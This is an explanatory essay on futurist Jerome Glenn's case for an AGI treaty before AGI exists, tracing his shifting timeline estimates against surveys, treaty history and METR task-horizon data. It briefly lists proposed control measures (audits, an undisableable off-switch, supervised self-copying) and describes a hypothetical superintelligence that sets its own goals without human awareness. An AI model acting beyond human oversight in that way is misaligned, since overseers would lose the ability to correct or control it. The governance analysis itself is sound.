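# Jerome Glenn on when AGI will arrive and why rules must come first

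## The argument as first made, 2021 to early 2023: a treaty may take as long as AGI

Jerome C. Glenn, a futurist in Washington, D.C., argues that governments must agree on international rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone builds it. AGI is, roughly, a machine that can deal with unfamiliar problems as broadly as a person can. Glenn made the case to the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, in October 2021, and to the European Commission in February 2023. Treaties take a long time to negotiate and AGI may arrive quickly, and Glenn thinks rules adopted after it arrives will be too late to be effective. In later years, the dates he cited for AGI drew nearer.

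Glenn co-founded the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future through some 70 groups around the world, and has run it since 1996, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Jerome C. Glenn*. He sits on the foundation's advisory board. The profile credits him with inventing the Futures Wheel, a forecasting method, in 1972, and with helping to draft a clause of SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. His degrees are in philosophy and in the teaching of social science. He later chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, and wrote *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He does not build AI systems, and he mostly takes his dates for AGI from people who do, or from people who survey them.

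### Three kinds of AI, and the conditions at the start

The fullest early statement is a paper that the European Commission requested for the planning of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to the announcement in The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence. Issues and Opportunities* (2023). Glenn also submitted the text to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN version, Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, has nearly the same wording, with the notes at the end.

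The Commission's version, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), sorts AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is software with a single purpose, such as playing chess or preparing a tax return. AGI can take on novel problems without being programmed for them in advance. It searches for information, learns from sensors, telephones people to interview them, and rewrites its own code to keep getting smarter. Humans still set its goals. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AGI that has advanced enough to set its own goals, without human awareness or understanding.

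This is a demanding definition of AGI. Glenn was dissatisfied with the usual phrase "human-level", since narrow programs had already passed human level at Go and at predicting how proteins fold. He put ChatGPT, then about three months old, in a "gray area" short of AGI, together with Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 different tasks. (Much later he would divide AGI itself into stages.)

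AGI and ASI differ, then, in who sets the goals, and Glenn focuses on what humans can still put in place before control passes, which he called the initial conditions. His list includes continuous auditing, an off-switch that the system cannot disable, human supervision of any self-copying, and a log of changes to the neural network, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It is less clear how much these conditions would settle. Glenn wrote in the summary that they will determine whether ASI benefits humanity, but in the body of the paper that they will "determine or at least influence" it. The weaker wording leaves room for later correction, but his argument about timing depends on there being little such room.

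### From slow treaties to an early start

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI may be possible in about ten years, or in ten to twenty.
2. A treaty on AGI, with a body able to enforce it, may take ten, twenty or more years.
3. Once AGI exists, it will change too fast for rules to catch up.
4. If the rules come after AGI, the initial conditions, and with them the character of any ASI, are left to chance.
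5. Therefore work on the treaty should start now.

Glenn's conclusion requires only that the chance of AGI within ten years is too large to ignore given what is at stake, not that AGI will probably arrive by then. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though they don't expect them to burn. Showing that AGI is more likely in 2060 than in 2033 therefore does not refute Glenn. A critic would have to show that the early dates are almost impossible, or dispute one of the other steps.

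The rules come first only if *D* + *L* < *A*, where *D* is the number of years governments wait before starting talks, *L* is the number of years a treaty takes from first talks to enforcement, and *A* is the number of years until AGI. In the 2021 slides, Glenn had AGI arriving "as soon as 10 years" from then, which means 2031 at the earliest. A ten-year treaty begun in 2021 would also take effect in 2031, and each year of delay would put the rules a year behind AGI. A ten-year treaty begun in February 2023 would take effect in 2033. Glenn was still writing of AGI within ten years at that point, so his estimate had moved to 2033 as well, which obscured the two years already lost.

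Glenn's case for starting early holds even if most experts expect AGI to be decades away. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on AI timelines, lists one from 2022 of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. On the crude assumption that the chance rises evenly between those years, a treaty in force in 2033 would have about a 15% chance of arriving too late, and one in force in 2043 about 28%. Each year of delay adds a little over one percentage point. These figures are only a rough guide to Glenn's AGI, which also rewrites itself and so is not quite the "human-level" AI in such surveys.

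Glenn's argument depends most on the claim that rules cannot catch up after AGI arrives. Without that claim, a late treaty would be a serious mistake, but one that governments could still correct. Glenn was less certain about this than his argument requires. He wrote that ASI might emerge from AGI almost immediately, after years, or never. A late treaty is plainly useless only in the first case. If ASI takes years to emerge, governments could still inspect AGI systems and license developers, though they would have to hurry. He describes such a rush in one of his scenarios, where countries and companies race, governments hastily put together a treaty without enforcement powers, and ASI emerges from the interaction of many AGIs without anyone noticing.

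In Glenn's favourable scenario, a UN agency creates an AGI to help improve the governance system, because only an AGI can keep up with other AGIs. If so, part of the system cannot exist until AGI does. His demand that the system be in place beforehand can then apply only to its laws and institutions.

Glenn wanted governance that could keep pace with AGI, that applied everywhere, and that existed before AGI did. He granted that this combination "seems impossible", but replied that sailing round the world and landing on the moon had seemed impossible too. Those examples show that people have been wrong about impossibility before, but not that they are wrong here. Unlike AGI governance, neither feat had to be finished before a competitor switched on a machine.

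### What the sources on timing can support

The paper has no single date for AGI. It has at least five horizons, which look like this when counted from February 2023:

| Horizon in the 2023 paper | Calendar years | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of the decade | By 2030 | "Some experts" |
| Within ten years | By 2033 | Some people working to develop AGI |
| Within ten to twenty years | 2033 to 2043 | "Some experts" |
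| "Likely to take ten more years" | About 2033 | Glenn's own |
| Not for many years, if ever | No date | Some others |

Most of these statements report only that somebody holds the view, and they can all be true together. In the fourth, however, Glenn wrote in his own voice that AGI was likely to take ten more years, and he used the figure to reassure readers that there was time to draw up the list of initial conditions and revisit it often. Elsewhere in the paper, the same ten years are the reason for haste.

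Glenn cited two editions of one web page, a compilation by the technology research firm AIMultiple, for the shortest horizon and again for "within ten years". The older edition, from December 2020, is titled with the opinion of 995 experts that AGI will come by 2060, about forty years after the page's date, which is weak support for a ten-year horizon. The later edition, AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024), covered five surveys and about 1,700 people. Its headline finding was that most participants in every survey expected AGI before 2060, but in the 2019 survey of 32 experts only 45% did, while 34% gave a later date and 21% said never. The nearest individual date it lists is 2030, from the entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg. The compilation can therefore support "some experts believe" only if "some" means very few, because the typical forecast it reported was decades later.

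Glenn could have used better evidence for the early dates. His argument needs only a small but serious probability, and the 2022 survey of a large group of researchers gave a 10% chance by 2029. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) presented the survey's results in the same month as Glenn's paper, so the survey was not obscure. The compilation itself later shifted towards earlier dates. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports that a later AIMultiple analysis of about 8,600 predictions put the expected date before 2040, some 20 years earlier than it had been. This supports his decision to take the early dates seriously, but not his choice of source in 2023.

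Glenn's other source for "within ten years" was a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced, posted on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the conditions. A single system must pass a certain kind of Turing test, score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn to explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. None of them requires a system to rewrite its own code or plan research, so a system could pass every test and still fall in Glenn's gray area.

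The forecasters distinguish weakly general AI from general AI. In late October 2025, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the Metaculus page for the weaker question, showed an estimate of October 2027, while the estimate for a separate question about "general AI" was June 2033. Reading the first date as a forecast for AGI would put its arrival more than five years earlier than the forecasters did.

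One of the two remaining notes cites an article on the trade site Datatechvibe for the words "within ten years" in the definition of AGI. Such an article can show that the claim was in circulation, but not that it was well founded. The other note cites the sceptics Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Glenn deserves credit for including them, since a sound argument that AGI is impossible would remove the first step of his case. The existence of sceptics only lowers the probability of early AGI, and the case for starting work holds even if that probability is fairly low.

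### How long treaties take

Glenn offered no source for his estimate that a treaty may take ten, twenty or more years. The estimate has some historical support, though the cases vary a good deal.

The closest in subject is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2019 a committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, in 2022 a second committee took over to draft and negotiate it, and on 17 May 2024 ministers adopted the text, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. Five years from first study to agreed text is quick, but the convention cannot enter into force until five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council, and three more months have passed (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The European Union ratified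 on 15 May 2026, according to a notice from the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists it as the only one of 21 signatories to have done so. Seven years after the work began, the convention still needed four more ratifications.

It is also a much easier treaty than the one Glenn wants. It does not regulate the technology itself, and a conference of the parties follows up on how they apply it, whereas Glenn wants continuous audits and an authority that could freeze an unlicensed AGI. China, which he counts among the leaders of the AGI race, has not signed.

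The record of nuclear diplomacy is more mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft non-proliferation treaty in 1965. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, less than five years after the drafts. Two rivals in an arms race can evidently move faster than Glenn's ten years when both want a treaty. But China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have them, never have. Glenn's rules must hold everywhere, because a single AGI built outside them could defeat their purpose. The non-proliferation treaty has not met that standard in more than fifty years.

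SALT II, the treaty Glenn is said to have worked on, took from 1972 to 1979 to negotiate. The US Senate never ratified it, but the United States kept to its limits until 1986. A treaty can therefore restrain governments before it becomes law, or even if it never does. Simply adding up the years leaves this out. Ten years is a fair guess for how long an AGI treaty would take, and perhaps a hopeful one if every leading country has to take part.

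### The objection that rules would come too early

Glenn thought that people who feared rules made too soon would stifle AGI's development overestimated the speed of diplomacy. He argued that it would take ten years or more to reach international agreements, create a governance system and begin implementing it, so developers would have at least that long before anyone could enforce rules against them. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), the web page for a study that later collected the views of 55 experts, gives the same reasoning but concludes only that it would be wise to begin exploring approaches to governance.

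This answers the objection, but Glenn also holds that the rules must be in force before AGI exists. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the treaty in 2033, developers will work without international rules until three years after AGI arrives. If both arrive in 2033, there is no margin. The reply is compatible with Glenn's requirement only if AGI takes longer than the treaty. If AGI arrived in 2043, for example, developers would work for ten years without international rules and then for ten years under them. But the early dates, which make the treaty urgent, would then be wrong.

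Glenn could avoid this problem with a faster treaty, and he did suggest that the EU draft its own text to speed agreement among the others. But if a treaty were in force by 2028, developers would face audits and licences while they were still building AGI, and the objection that rules slow development would return. He would then have to argue that the safeguards are worth any delay they cause. He does not argue this in his reply and says only that the rules will be slow to arrive, which leaves open whether faster rules would do harm.

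## 2023 and 2024: fifty-five experts and a shorter horizon

In February 2023 Glenn took his dates for AGI largely from web pages. Within months he could cite a better source, the opinions of people who build AI or study it for a living. They appeared in The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the report on the first phase of a study of how to govern AGI. In the introduction, the project's team wrote that AGI could arrive "in less than ten years", dropping the range of ten to twenty years that Glenn had still used in February.

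### How the team gathered the views

A steering committee reviewed articles, conference papers and online material, drew up 22 questions and chose 55 "experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. Participants answered only the questions they wanted to. The team interviewed some, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from online statements.

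The study did not consistently mark which answers came from interviews and which came from existing material. The list of participants has Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog", and the words credited to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft come from a scientific paper on GPT-4. For many of the others, it is unclear whether "a few years" is counted from a 2023 interview or an older talk. ChatGPT also answered two questions, though it is not one of the 55.

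The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase. The institute had an interest in the subject, since it was then campaigning for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two of its people, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, are among the 55 experts, but neither gave a date for AGI, so the short horizon came from others.

### Who gave a date

None of the 22 questions asked when AGI would arrive. The nearest one asked how participants saw the path from today's AI to AGI. Thirty-one people have answers under it, and only seven of them attached a number of years, or "a few years", to the arrival of AGI or something beyond it. Here they are with three of the doubters:

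| Participant | View of timing | Counted from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman, Cornell University | General AI possible by 2025 | 2025 |
| Anonymous, retired from the OECD | AGI and ASI possible in one to five years | 2024 to 2028 |
| Ben Goertzel, head of SingularityNET | Roughly human-level AGI perhaps in a few years | Later 2020s |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | A significant probability that superhuman AI is a few years away | Later 2020s |
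| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Possible in a few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Perhaps 20 years or less, with five not ruled out | By 2043, possibly 2028 |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | At least a decade for the missing ideas, perhaps another to make them work at scale, possibly much longer | After 2033, perhaps well after 2043 |
| Daphne Koller, Stanford University | Closer than before, but still far away | No date |
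| Juan Del Ser, Tecnalia | Far from AGI in the strict sense | No date |
| Pedro Domingos, University of Washington | Sceptical that deep learning alone will get there | No date |

Six of the seven dated statements allow for AGI within ten years, which is enough to support the word "could", though some are stronger than others. Hinton had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and he only declined to rule out five. Bengio's statement is stronger than it first appears, because AI that surpasses people in general would presumably already be AGI. Russell was the exception. He thought that AI still lacked, among other things, a real understanding of language and the world, and that the date was very hard to predict.

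A collection like this cannot settle how probable early AGI was. If the committee had invited six more people who shared Goertzel's outlook, the number of short dates would have doubled without AGI becoming any more likely. In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, their slides for a Finnish discussion of the findings, Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) recorded complaints that the participants were mostly men and mostly from the United States or China. The group that gave dates was narrower still, since it included none of the eight participants from Chinese and Russian institutions.

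Hassabis and Goertzel also run organisations that are trying to build AGI, and they may be optimistic about their own work. Hassabis's later estimate allows a partial check on this. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he told *Time* that AGI could be five to ten years away. That interview dates from April 2025, so the outer limit of his estimate had moved from 2033 to 2035 in two years.

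Expecting AGI soon also did not mean supporting Glenn's treaty. Goertzel, who gave one of the earliest dates for AGI, thought it "kind of hopeless" to expect governments to keep up with AI, and predicted that countries would sign treaties and disobey them. Russell, who gave the latest date, wanted to start with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument that early AGI calls for an early treaty depends on whether treaties work, and the experts disagreed about that at least as much as they did about dates.

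The retired OECD participant's reasoning was closest to Glenn's. This person wrote that the timing was highly uncertain, but the stakes were so high that it was more prudent to plan for a short timeline. To get rules sooner, the participant suggested starting with US law, then making an agreement between the United States and China, and adding other countries as they develop advanced AI. A universal treaty would still be necessary eventually, but the countries most likely to build AGI would not have to wait for it.

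### What a larger survey adds

Researchers who were not picked for their opinions provide a better guide to how likely early AGI seemed in 2023. In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, this time covering six venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses, and 1,714 answers to the main question on timing.

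The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined the answers into a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the dates were 2029 and 2060.

The change matters for Glenn's argument because it raises the chance that a treaty would come too late. If the chance rises evenly between the two dates, as in the rough calculation for the 2022 survey, it is about 22% for a treaty in force in 2033, up from 15%, and 42% for one in force in 2043, up from 28%. Each year of delay now adds two percentage points instead of a little over one. ITU reads the survey similarly, as giving a 25% chance by the early 2030s. So "in less than ten years" was defensible in 2023 if readers understood it as roughly a one-in-four or one-in-five chance.

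Even that is shaky, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a combined answer 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put the same point 34 years away. A separate group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, put the 50% date at 2116 and the 10% date at 2037. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap of nearly 70 years between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations is hard to explain except by the way people think about the two questions. On the occupations question, the chance of AGI within ten years was below 10%. Glenn's case could still hold if that were right, but there would be less reason to hurry.

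The survey also bears on Glenn's claim that rules cannot catch up once AGI exists. AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions soon after reaching the human level. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected governments to have some time left after AGI arrived, but was not confident enough of this to make it safe to delay the rules.

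These figures record what researchers believed in 2023, and such beliefs can change quickly. Grace and colleagues point out that the 50% date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier in a single year. Anyone planning a treaty around 2047 would have had to allow for another shift of that size.

### The dates in Glenn's own documents

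The shorter horizon replaced the older one gradually. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), the press release of 22 August, announced that AGI could arrive "in the next few years" and attributed this to the Phase 1 report. Some of the experts had said so, but the team itself had written "in less than ten years". The release also changed a quotation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the report, Sutskever thought that "next token prediction", the method by which language models learn to continue a text, could surpass human intelligence. The press release replaced that phrase with "the next advance", which turned his claim about how far a technique might go into a claim that the next step might be enough.

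Four weeks later, on 19 September, Heinonen and Pättikangas presented the same study in Finland and still put AGI ten to twenty years away, as Glenn's February paper had. They also repeated Glenn's reassurance that rules would come too slowly to stifle AGI. On the shorter timeline in the Phase 1 introduction, rules made that slowly would have come too late.

Glenn himself went back to a later date that November. In *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything*, an essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, he described how life might ideally look in 2040, with AGI emerging by the mid-2030s and basic incomes becoming affordable at about the same time. Rainie and Anderson (2024) published it the following February in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, with more than 150 other answers from what they called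 a nonscientific canvassing. Glenn could evidently still picture AGI arriving more than ten years later, while his own organisation was telling journalists that it might be a few years away, although he was describing an ideal rather than making a forecast, and the editors had set the year 2040.

### Phase 2 and "3-5 years"

The second phase, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023, was a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in April 2024, contains the survey's 12 questions. Six are about rules for AGI and the agency that would apply them, six are about models of global governance, and none is about when AGI will arrive.

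In the summary, the team wrote that many AGI experts believed AGI could exist "in 3-5 years", between 2027 and 2029, but cited no source. One participant, commenting on a question about design rules, had volunteered a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years. In Phase 1, perhaps five of the 55 experts had said something compatible with three to five years, counting Hinton's refusal to rule out five, so "several experts" would have been accurate.

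The size of the panel is also easy to get wrong. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. In the published text, a footnote mark directly after 229 makes it look like 2292. The same passage lists 113 people as giving no answer, which would leave 225. Other accounts give 299 or 335 participants. The 299 is probably a slip for 229, and the 335 probably counts people who signed in.

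Phase 2 does not estimate when AGI will arrive, but it helps with a difficulty in Glenn's favourable scenario of 2023, where a UN agency needs its own AGI to keep up with other AGIs. The model that participants rated highest would pair a body of governments, companies and other groups with a set of narrow AI systems. Narrow systems already exist, so this body could start work before AGI arrives. However, only 51% of participants expected the model to be highly effective. Dale Moore, a consultant to the US Defense Department, had already given a reason for doubt in Phase 1, when he argued that a control system has to be more complex than whatever it controls.

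### What counted as narrow

While the predicted dates for AGI moved closer, the Millennium Project distinguished it more sharply from narrow AI. The Phase 2 summary classifies generative AI as narrow, whereas Glenn had earlier placed it in a gray area. *AGI Background*, the project's June 2024 briefing, describes generative AI as a narrow, pre-trained tool and says AGI would act more like an agent and keep learning from moment to moment. The briefing also mentions "human-level AI" as another name for AGI, a phrase Glenn had found inadequate the year before.

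Lambert Hogenhout, who heads data analytics at the UN Secretariat, had predicted this kind of adjustment in Phase 1. He thought AGI would come gradually, almost unnoticed, because people would keep revising what counted as merely "smart AI". By 2023, he argued, the latest generative tools already had features that people would once have called AGI. If he was right, a horizon of three to five years is hard to test, because readers in 2027 may disagree about whether a system is AGI or an improved narrow tool.

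### The request to the United Nations

In the June briefing the team wrote that AGI "could emerge within this decade", or by about 2030. On 9 September 2024 the Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent an open letter with 230 signatories to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the UN General Assembly. They warned that many versions of unregulated AGI could be released on the internet "within the coming decade", according to Angelica (2024) in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. (Amara Angelica advises the Millennium Project and belonged to its Phase 1 team.) The letter's decade ends in 2034, and its warning concerns a different event, since the first AGI could exist for some time before many versions were released on the internet.

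The signatories wanted a special session on AGI, and a resolution to set up a committee that would draft a UN convention on AI, with one part for narrow systems and one for AGI. Glenn allowed ten years for a treaty, so one begun in September 2024 would take effect in 2034, just as the letter's decade ended. If AGI came three to five years after April 2024, the treaty would take effect five to seven years too late, and only faster measures could put rules in place first. The June briefing included a national licensing system for AGI in the United States, and simulations, prepared by the US standards agency NIST, to test an AGI's safety before it got a licence, both of which would be faster than a treaty.

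## 2025: the UN panel and "within five years"

The open letter of September 2024 went to the president of the UN General Assembly, and seven weeks later Glenn made the same case to former presidents of the Assembly. Glenn (2024) wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) had invited him to Seoul to discuss AGI "that we could have within this decade". Nine former presidents attended and decided to form a committee of experts to propose a global framework for AI, according to The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024).

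David Wood, a London futurist and friend of Glenn's who writes the blog dw2, later linked the Seoul Declaration to a shorter timeline. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), he quoted what he presented as an extract from it, according to which many AGI experts believe that AGI "could be achieved within 1-5 years". The passage comes from the expert panel's terms of reference, annexed to its report in UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch translation. The terms cite the declaration as a separate document, and neither Glenn nor The Peninsula mentions the figure in describing the meeting. It is safer to read "1-5 years" as part of the panel's brief than as the view of nine former presidents. The brief also required the panel to stress the urgency of the subject, so the report's urgent tone is weak evidence of what the members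 would have concluded on their own.

Glenn chaired the nine-member panel. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were its best-known scientists, and Lan Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Renan Araujo works on AI policy at a research institute, and Joon Ho Kwak advises South Korea's AI safety institute. The other three had links to Glenn's earlier work. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for the 2023 study, and José Jaime Villalobos works there. Mariana Todorova chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node.

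The UNCPGA is separate from the General Assembly, and in its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), from its meeting that April, it hoped the Assembly would admit it as a permanent observer. The Council also welcomed the panel's interim report and asked for a final version to send to the Assembly's president. The final report came out on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). NDTV and Oneindia, in *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action*, both credited the warning to "The United Nations" in their opening sentences and named the Council only afterwards. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that the UN's member governments had endorsed the warning, but they had not voted on it.

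### "This decade" and "five years"

The panel acknowledged that people disagree about when to expect AGI, but wrote that all its members believed it might well arrive within the decade. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, Glenn and others put the date in several ways:

| Text | Wording | Whose view | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference, around the end of 2024 | "within 1-5 years" | Many AGI experts | About the end of 2029 |
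| Panel report, May 2025 | "might well be developed within this decade" | All nine panel members | End of 2029 or 2030 |
| Glenn's slides, June 2025 | "might well be developed within 5 Years" | "This Panel" | June 2030 |
| Glenn's *Horizons* essay, 2025 | "within five years" | Many AGI experts | 2030 |

Glenn's slides, *Future of AGI*, therefore paraphrase the panel's date fairly. The difference in wording will matter more as time passes, because the decade ends on a fixed date, while "within five years" points to a later date each time someone repeats it. Readers in 2031 will be able to tell whether the panel was right.

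The panel did not give a probability, and "might well" covers a wide range, which may be why Russell could agree to it. Two years earlier he had thought that the missing ideas alone would take at least a decade. He may have changed his mind, or thought early arrival unlikely but too likely to ignore.

The report's forecast became stronger as it was reused and translated. The panel wrote that many forms of AGI "could emerge" before the end of the decade. Glenn reused the sentence in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, an essay for the foreign-policy journal *Horizons*, but changed "could emerge" to "are expected to emerge". UNCPGA's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral*, the Brazilian translation, in one place has AGI "probably" arriving this decade where the English has "might well". Glenn's argument needs only the weaker version, so strengthening it gained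 him little and gave critics a bolder forecast to attack.

The definition of AGI also varied. In the terms of reference, AGI can edit its own code, as in Glenn's 2023 paper. In the body of the report, it is AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the second definition without editing its own code. Glenn returned to self-editing AGI in the essay, so its "five years" and the report's "this decade" may refer to different events. He now put AI agents in the grey area where ChatGPT had been in 2023.

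### How long a task can AI finish?

The panel's first footnote cites a paper to support the statement that industry leaders and experts expect AGI could emerge this decade. The paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures AI performance and does not survey expectations. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's 50% time horizon.

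Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month of about 167 hours is 200 times as long as 50 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would grow 200-fold in between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years, reaching a month in the autumn of 2029. METR's researchers therefore predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

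This forecast closely matches the panel's date, but it is about software. A model that fails half the time also falls well short of an autonomous AGI. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models take about 14 months, or two doublings, to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

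Progress has since been faster than the trend the panel cited. In January METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached a working week in mid-2028. At the new pace, they would reach a working month in mid-2027, more than two years earlier than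 on the old trend.

The speed of improvement is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the easy stretch, from about 2 to 30 minutes, by 2025, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on what has happened since.

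Work that nobody can check automatically is a bigger problem for anyone inferring AGI from the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Under the panel's definition, AGI has to match people at most cognitive tasks, many of which require this kind of judgement.

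On Glenn's definition, AI's ability to improve AI matters more. The panel cited the growing use of AI in AI research as a reason progress might speed up. Newsroom America also mentions a November 2026 METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a system may help improve its successors well before it has good judgement about everything else.

### Scaling, money and company leaders

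In his June slides, though not in the report, Glenn added that many experts use "scaling laws" to predict AGI before 2030. A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its size, training data and computing power increase. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the errors that can still be removed. The law does not specify the error rate at which a model becomes AGI, so a forecaster has to assume that rate to predict a date.

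ITU recorded the opposing view in 2025, citing an Apple study in which reasoning models faltered as problems became more complex. Models have since completed longer software tasks, which weakens this objection. Glenn's statement that expert estimates "have fallen from decades to single-digit years" was true of only some experts, as ITU still reported a 50% chance of AGI by 2047.

The panel also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, but as evidence of rapid recent progress and early signs of danger, not of when AGI will arrive. Bengio chaired that report too, so it is not fully independent of the panel. Investment is even weaker evidence. The panel described the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were committing as the largest research and development effort in history, and Glenn compared it with ten Manhattan Projects. CFG, a European think tank, also argues in *Beyond the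 AI Hype* that investment, technical progress and shorter expert timelines together suggest AGI is years rather than decades away. Spending buys more experiments and computing power, but investors could earn the return they expect from useful products that fall short of AGI.

Glenn quoted three business figures on when AGI would arrive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in "the next five or 10 years", which in March 2025 meant 2030 to 2035. Only the start of that range is about soon enough to fit the panel's "within five years". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, described a "San Francisco Consensus" that AGI was three to five years away.

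Hassabis and Altman run companies that compete for customers, staff and capital, and predicting that AGI will come soon helps them attract all three. Schmidt no longer runs Google but invests in AI companies, and he was reporting an opinion common in the industry. These men may still be right, and they see unreleased systems that outsiders do not. Fortune (2025) quoted academics who were more doubtful. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested that the gap between academics and industry might simply reflect career choices, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company building it.

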